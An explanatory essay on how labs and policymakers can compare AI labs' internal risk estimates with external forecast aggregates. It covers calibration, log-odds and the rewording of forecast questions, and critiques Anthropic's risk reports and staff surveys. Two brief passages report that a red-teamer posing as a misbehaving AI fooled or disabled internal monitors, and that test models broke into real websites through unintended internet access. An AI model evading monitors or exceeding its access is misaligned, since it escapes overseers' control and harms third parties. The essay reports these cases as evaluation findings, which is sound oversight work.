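# How labs and policymakers should weigh internal AI risk estimates against external aggregates

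## Internal estimates, external aggregates and the choice between them

Companies that build advanced AI estimate how capable and dangerous their models are. Outsiders also make estimates, through surveys, forecasting platforms, expert panels and prediction markets, and the results are often far apart. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation without human help. A few months later, the median expert on a large outside panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, if it came this century at all, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A lab that believes Amodei's estimate needs safeguards for self-improving systems ready within a release or two, while an official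 who believes the panel's can let a rule go through years of ordinary drafting.

Some of this gap arises because the forecasts concern different events. The panel's AGI had to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and AI could plausibly learn to build its successor well before that. But the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, who run the panel, found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

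### Who makes each kind of estimate

An internal estimate is a probability, date or risk level that an organisation building AI produces with information outsiders lack. The most formal version is the risk report, in which a company argues how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. These reports often use words where a forecaster would use numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" (roughly, a dangerous tendency throughout a model's behaviour that its developers have missed) "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment "low".

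Much of the evidence for claims like these stays inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied substantially on its own suites of AI research tasks, its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used its models. Staff impressions can also become estimates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that internal models multiply their work about twelvefold. The dates executives publicly predict are internal estimates too, usually extrapolated from what they see in the company.

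An external aggregate is one figure that someone makes by pooling the judgments of many people outside the organisation. Four sorts of producer matter most:

- Expert surveys. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 date, questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders every month. The presence of industry leaders means that the line between inside and outside is not perfectly clean.
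- Panels of superforecasters, people whom researchers chose for unusually accurate past forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. LEAP surveys them alongside its experts, and their median date for AGI was 2047.
- Open platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability and the site combines the entries.
- Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar, a price of 30 cents is roughly a 30% probability.

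According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or outperform the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but it is still unknown how far that skill extends to less traditional ones.

A single outside figure can hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. When the median forecast is 2050, many of the experts therefore expect a quite different date.

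A high-access review falls between the two kinds of estimate. A company shows outsiders its non-public evidence, and they form their own view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a regulator, the possible crossing may matter more than the agreement that catastrophic risk was low.

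### Information, skill and incentives

Insiders and outsiders differ in what they know, in how well they forecast and in what they stand to gain from a given answer.

The value of private information became clear in November 2026. After months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, although these forecasters already expected faster progress than most outsiders did. They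 now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they cite METR's report as the biggest single reason.

Outsiders who lack the evidence can be badly wrong, but having the evidence does not make someone right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of what the reviewers saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster, so readers of the public version have to take part of the argument on trust.

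Outsiders can also reach a different conclusion from the company's. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met when capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, concluded from the public text that the company had already met it.

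Forecasting skill is different from knowledge of a field. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

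Experts and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, LEAP asked for the best score any model would reach in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, and the median expert answered 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The next spring, the panel forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts gave 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

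Markets have a better general record. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that market probabilities were highly calibrated, meaning that events occurred about as often as the probabilities implied. But according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Good average calibration across all the contracts is weak evidence that markets are reliable on the few questions an AI regulator cares about.

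Labs' incentives are the usual reason for discounting what they say, and a reasonable one, but they don't show which way to correct an estimate. A lab gains when investors believe its models will soon be very powerful, and also when regulators believe the same models are safe to release. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 essay by the writer Benjamin Todd, compared AI chief executives with tobacco executives speaking on the safety of tobacco, and thought their dates a weak data point. Competition adds pressure too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legal requirements for risk assessment, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real". A lab can also have power over what its critics publish. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua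 and Barnes, 2026), although it did neither and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Outsiders have interests too, though smaller ones, since a forecaster known for long timelines may damage their reputation by abandoning them.

The record so far does not support dismissing lab leaders' forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly, as events they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This comparison covers a single period of fast progress, which makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look more accurate. Even so, the results fit poorly with the view that executives' forecasts are mere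 salesmanship.

### Probability and log-odds

Labs and governments need such figures as probabilities to weigh them against each other. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) recommends that officials assign likelihoods to outcomes, and update them, whenever they must act under uncertainty. People can then do arithmetic with the claims. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, even odds that this happens by 2050. Someone who holds both views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This person therefore thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not, though readers could take the headline date to mean the opposite.

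The odds of an event with probability p are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if a dangerous capability is on its way as if it is not. The result raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises them to 16:9, or 64%.

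The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and using them turns the multiplication into addition. The example starts at −2.20 and each result adds 1.39, giving a total of 0.58, which converts back to 64%. The addition is correct only if the evidence is independent. If the second result is the first one reported again by someone else, adding it counts the same evidence twice, and errors that sources share cause the same problem on a larger scale.

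Log-odds also show the size of disagreements about rare events. Estimates of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, as much as those of 50% and 91%. Moving from one estimate to the other takes evidence about ten times as likely under one outcome as under the other. Many disputes about catastrophic risk are of this kind.

### Calibration and the Brier score

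A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a model will pass each of ten tests this year, and it passes three. If she gave every test a 30% chance, she was perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts did not show which tests the model was more likely to pass.

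The Brier score measures both. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Forecasting 50% on every question always gives a score of 0.25. The forecaster who says 30% throughout scores 0.21. A second forecaster, who says 75% on four of the questions, three of which come true, and 5% on the other six, none of which do, scores 0.08. If she had said 99% on those four, her score would have been 0.10, because the larger penalty for her one miss would have outweighed the gains on the other three.

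Scores like these can only separate skill from luck over many questions. Suppose events of some type happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, but the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.09 due to chance. It would take around 340 independent questions for the better forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Nobody has a record that long on AI catastrophes, so evidence of skill has to come from other questions that resolve sooner.

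### Why averaging works, and when it does not

Early in the twentieth century, Francis Galton showed that the average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than the individual guesses. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace a large literature back to that result. A small example shows how averaging helps. Three forecasters answer three questions, and all three events happen. Each forecaster says 90% on two questions and 30% on the third, but the 30% falls on a different question for each. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.17, while their average forecast, 70% on every question, has a better score of 0.09.

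The gain arises because the Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the members' scores minus the variance of their forecasts around that average (here 0.17 − 0.08 = 0.09). The average forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, and it can beat most or all of them when they make mistakes on different questions. If the three forecasters had all gone wrong on the same question, their forecasts would have been identical, the variance would have been zero, and the average would have scored no better than any one of them.

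Averaging does not turn poor forecasts into good ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters, on a scale where zero means equal performance. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, practically a tie, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Choosing which bots to include made a large difference in this comparison, whereas McAndrew and colleagues found that elaborate weighting schemes have usually improved only marginally on equal weights, and that researchers do not agree on a best pooling formula.

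### The order of the work

The order of the steps below matters because a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones. For example, if two forecasts are about different events, no choice of weights makes their average meaningful.

1. Align the two estimates, so that both concern the same event, period and conditions.
2. Examine how the lab and the outside group each arrived at its figure.
3. Defer to one side on the parts of the question where it clearly knows more, which means adopting its estimate there in place of one's own.
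4. Combine what is left into a single probability or range.
5. Correct the result for errors that the sources share.
6. Act on it, and write down beforehand what new evidence would change the decision.

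## Checking that both estimates answer the same question

Two forecasts can differ because the forecasters answered different questions. Rewording the questions to match removes that part of the gap without anyone having to decide who forecasts better. The event, date, conditions, and scope all need checking, as does the statistic that summarises the answers, such as a median or a mean.

### The event

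AI forecasters use several terms for AI that matches or replaces people, and some require much more capable AI than others. The research group AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour". The AI Futures Project, Lifland and his colleagues' forecasting group, prefers milestones inside an AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast an "automated coder", while the group's November update was about a "superhuman AI researcher". Labs also set their own thresholds.

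| Milestone | Used by | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
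| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| "Dramatically accelerated" progress | Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, or soon will be, plausibly because of AI |

The two AI Futures milestones compare AI alone with humans alone. A company could have an automated coder and still employ thousands of engineers, because people and AI together may do better than either alone. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to outperform humans at every task, including surgery and wiring a house. Anthropic's threshold does not require AI to replace anyone. It is also much lower than the ability to compress years of progress into months, which AI developers have identified as a key capability to monitor, according to METR (2025).

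Using closer definitions narrows the gap between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel, whose median date for AGI is 2050. The AI Futures milestone closest to the panel's AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but they give this broader milestone only a 35–65% chance before 2028. Most of the disagreement remains, because the panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance even by 2039.

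Small differences in a definition can matter too. In the main text of an article, the Forecasting Research Institute described the panel's AGI as outperforming the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks, but a footnote has the phrase "top human performance on the vast majority" of tasks. Anyone using the 2050 date should check the wording that panelists saw.

Nearly equivalent definitions can produce very different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,714 researchers answered a question about high-level machine intelligence and 774 answered one about full automation of labour. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every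 occupation, and the two dates should be close. They were 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The researchers do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have counted an occupation as automated only once employers had adopted the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

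### The date

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe needs to specify a time period. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without specifying a time horizon in the interview cited. Readers can't convert his estimate into a figure for 2030 or 2100 without asking him what period he meant.

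If both estimates have deadlines, converting one to the other's period requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest is a constant yearly rate. Suppose an outside panel gives a catastrophe a 20% chance by the end of 2100, while a lab's estimate covers the three years from the end of 2026. Counting from the same date, the panel's period is 74 years, and the chance of avoiding the catastrophe throughout is 80%. A constant yearly risk r therefore satisfies (1 − r)^74 = 0.8, which makes r about 0.3%. The risk over three years is 1 − 0.8^(3/74), or about 0.9%.

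But a forecaster may think the next few years are the most dangerous, perhaps because safety methods are immature. Suppose the yearly rate halves every five years. A 20% chance is −ln(0.8), or 0.223, on a scale where the risks of successive years add up. About 34% of that total falls in the first three years, which contribute 0.34 × 0.223 = 0.076. That is a probability of 1 − e^(−0.076), or 7.3%, eight times the constant-rate figure. If nobody can build a dangerous enough system before 2030, the same 20% implies a three-year risk of zero.

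Extending a short-term forecast to a later date is just as risky. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. If the annual risk stayed constant, 10% in ten years would become 54% by 2100. Someone who expects the danger either to strike early or to pass would reject that number. Asking forecasters for probabilities at two or three dates is better than guessing how they think the risk changes over time.

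### The conditions

Many AI forecasts depend on a condition that people tend to drop when they repeat the number. The AI Futures date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Klainerman cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

To convert a conditional estimate into an unconditional one, a reader also needs the probability that the condition holds and the probability of the event if it does not. Suppose she accepts the 70%, thinks there is a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and believes that either would cut the risk to 10%. Her unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown should look at the conditional figures, because they describe the risk under each option, but it needs the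 unconditional figure for emergency planning.

LEAP's 2050 date is also conditional, because it assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s.

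Adding a condition can also show what forecasters disagree about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether progress in the next few years could compress the six years of advances from 2018 to 2024 into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, more than double the superforecasters' original figure. The superforecasters' low estimate seems to have come largely from doubt that such systems would arrive soon, which tests of new models can address directly.

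### The scope

An estimate may concern one model, one company or the whole world. Anthropic's description of the risk as low covers its current models, while its researcher's 10% covers AI in general over a decade, so the two don't contradict each other. Suppose five companies each release two models a year for ten years, and every release carries an independent 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Each company could reasonably call each release low-risk, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. The total would be lower if the releases tended to be dangerous or safe together.

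Scope also affects capability forecasts. METR's estimate of doubled progress covered only Anthropic, and other companies may be moving more slowly. The LEAP panel counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, but a lab's staff may be referring to a model that isn't for sale. A lab could therefore be right that it has AGI months before any system meets the panel's definition.

### The statistic

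On one AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of high answers pulled up the mean. A lab's estimate of 15% would be three times the median but close to the mean. Both statistics are valid, but both sides of a comparison need to use the same one, and a single insider's estimate is neither a median nor a mean.

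Dates also complicate the comparison, because a forecaster's most likely year can be well before her median. Suppose she gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 7% in 2030 and 5% in 2031, and spreads the rest over later decades. Her most likely year is 2028, but her median is 2031, when her probabilities reach a total of 50%. If she also thinks that AGI may never arrive, her forecast has no mean year.

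Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts of surveys must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. For example, the survey date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is the year in which the average of the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, calls this a median estimate, but it may differ from the median respondent's date.

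### How wording moves answers

Even after these checks, the form of a question can change the result. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by fixed years, and the other half in what year it would reach fixed probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The researchers do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. A lab that asks its staff only for dates should expect earlier answers than the published survey figure, even if its staff hold the same views as the survey's respondents.

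Wording does not always matter this much. The same survey included three versions of a question about extinction or severe disempowerment, and their medians were all 5% or 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median, in the 40–60% range, when the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of one of these questions before the event. The median among the AI researchers was 5%. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and replaced free answers with ranges, but the audience was also self-selected and answered more than two years later, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown.

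*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest known shift. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The institute then gave people from the same sample a list of example odds, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

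The follow-up both changed the answer format and supplied examples, and commenters on the announcement disagreed about which mattered more. Experts and superforecasters did not take this version, and their answers may shift less because they have thought about the subject or are used to small probabilities. Still, it is not safe to compare a percentage from one survey with odds from another when the event is rare.

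For example, the institute misreported a result from LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025. It had given panelists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute first reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

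A share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 23% while giving rapid progress almost no chance. Another expert could also answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and otherwise expects no such votes. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This figure cannot be averaged with a lab's probability of rapid progress. In the panel's later AGI question, the institute avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree.

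### A template for restating two estimates

The restated question should fit into one sentence: "Will [event, and how we will judge whether it happened] occur [in this model, at this company, or anywhere] by [date], given [conditions]?" The comparison should then give each side's estimate as a probability for that question and list every conversion made. Here is the template filled in for the Anthropic researcher's estimate and the AI Impacts median.

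| | Researcher | Survey | Restated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Human extinction |
| Date | Within ten years | None | End of 2036 |
| Conditions | None in the reported figure | None | None |
| Scope | AI in general | AI in general | Any AI, anywhere |
| Statistic | One person's estimate | Median of 1,321 answers | One probability from each side |
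| Figure | Over 10% | 5% | Over 10% against at most 5% |

The survey figure becomes "at most 5%" because respondents considered other outcomes besides extinction, and adding a deadline can only lower the probability. In this case, matching the questions makes the gap between the two estimates wider than the gap between the headline figures.

If a conversion depends on an assumption, the last column should hold a range. For instance, the panel's 20% by 2100 converts to a three-year risk of zero to 7.3% under the assumptions tried above. A lab whose three-year estimate is 3% may therefore agree with the panel, and should ask it for a three-year forecast before going further.

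## Examining a lab's internal estimate

Once the two estimates concern the same question, the next step is to find out how the lab arrived at its own. Labs usually publish a phrase such as "very low risk" rather than a calculation. The phrase is based on test results, usage records, staff opinions and extrapolation, and an error in any of these can make it inaccurate.

### From test scores to "very low risk"

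Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers the danger of automated research. AI could speed up science so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations or, if the AI has dangerous goals of its own, causes a catastrophe directly. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was "far from" able to automate the research fully.

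The evidence for such a claim usually starts with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that evaluators can score. A benchmark can rule out a dangerous ability only while models still fail at it. Once models reach the top scores, which researchers call saturation, the benchmark can't show how much further their abilities go. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by February. The problem remained in August, when the company rated the risk "low" with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

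Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. How much this speeds up development depends on how much of the work is writing code. Dubach (2026) puts that share at 25–35% for software development in general. At 30%, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would leave 70% of the work, so development would go 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. The share may differ at an AI lab, and AI now helps with other parts of the work too, so an outsider needs to know how staff spend their time before drawing conclusions from usage data like these.

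Labs also treat the absence of alarms from their monitoring as evidence that nothing is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the monitors would catch a real problem. If they never raise false alarms, the absence of an alarm divides the odds of a problem by ten when they would catch it 90% of the time, but only by two when they would catch it half the time. METR (2026) sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and play the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one of Anthropic's own tests, in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when it later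 reviewed its records.

Extrapolation adds its own errors because the same scores can fit several trends. For example, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, changing one assumption about task difficulty produced estimated speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

The last step in a lab's estimate is choosing a word to describe the risk. Anthropic's February report called the risk from automated research "very low" in its summary table and "low" elsewhere. The August commentary describes the rating as staying at "low", so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen. The simplest remedy is to ask the lab what range of probabilities each phrase covers.

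### Sixteen answers

Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it based its February conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR, which saw the questions, considered one of them crucial. In that question, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

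Five of the 16 people first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message, and its explanation was that they had either been judging a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model after thinking again. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people gave the model less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, and issued a second version of its review on that basis.

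Even a unanimous result would have shown little, because someone who thought the chance was 2% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 40%. Suppose that only a model able to replace researchers could cause this kind of catastrophe, and that the staff were right to put the chance of such a model below 50%. Unanimity would then show only that the risk was less than half of what it would be if the model certainly had the ability. With a "<1%" option, which METR recommends, it could have shown that the risk was less than a hundredth of what it would be in that case. METR classed the coarse options as a significant issue.

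METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even without pressure. Suppose eight of 16 people think a model is likely to reach a threshold and eight think it unlikely, but two in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The first count is still eight to eight. If the lab then checks only the "likely" answers, it corrects the two mistakes there but misses the two among the "unlikely" answers, and the count becomes six "likely" to ten "unlikely".

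The survey's wording may also have influenced answers. Its title included ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stronger safeguards, and according to its first line, staff answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do, but rated it, like the small sample, as a minor issue.

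METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still become much faster. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have detected this possibility. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences, assuming that AI would automate its own field first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

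METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. Other evidence from outside the report persuaded METR. It had done its own evaluation of the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

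A reviewer needs to judge a lab's conclusion separately from its argument, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. Outside evidence for the conclusion, such as months of uneventful public use, won't always be available. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping one of its strongest models for internal use. A model that is never released has no record of public use, so its risk rating has to rest on the lab's own evidence.

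### How well staff judge the help they get from AI

METR also doubted that staff could answer questions like these accurately, because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach. The tools in that trial were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown doesn't show how current models affect speed. Developers may still misjudge that effect, but the trial was small, and METR knows of no other study that has both surveyed and timed the same people.

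METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but later judged the results unreliable because more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, and of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

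Much of the problem comes from what surveys measure. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but if she would not have built it without AI, the project gains very little. METR considers value the better guide to research progress, and guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been thinking about speed.

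Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff are closer to the truth, but they may have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the sample may not be typical of technical workers.

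The gap is even larger between the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff reported in October and METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Brinsa notes that the staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra shows how both figures could be right. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the overall pace of progress takes a threefold speed-up in algorithms (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If algorithms accounted for two thirds, a 2.5-fold speed-up is enough.

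Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both are about equally important, in a model where output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

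The match supports the polls less than it seems to, because the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour has an exponent of two thirds instead of a half, tripling output takes only 5.2 times the labour. Still, the calculation shows why nobody should treat a staff member's personal speed-up as the whole company's, or dismiss it as absurd because the company's progress has only doubled.

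### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic would reach the threshold in its safety policy if AI doubled the speed of its research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

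Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If that estimate has a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but hardly enough to justify an unqualified "not yet".

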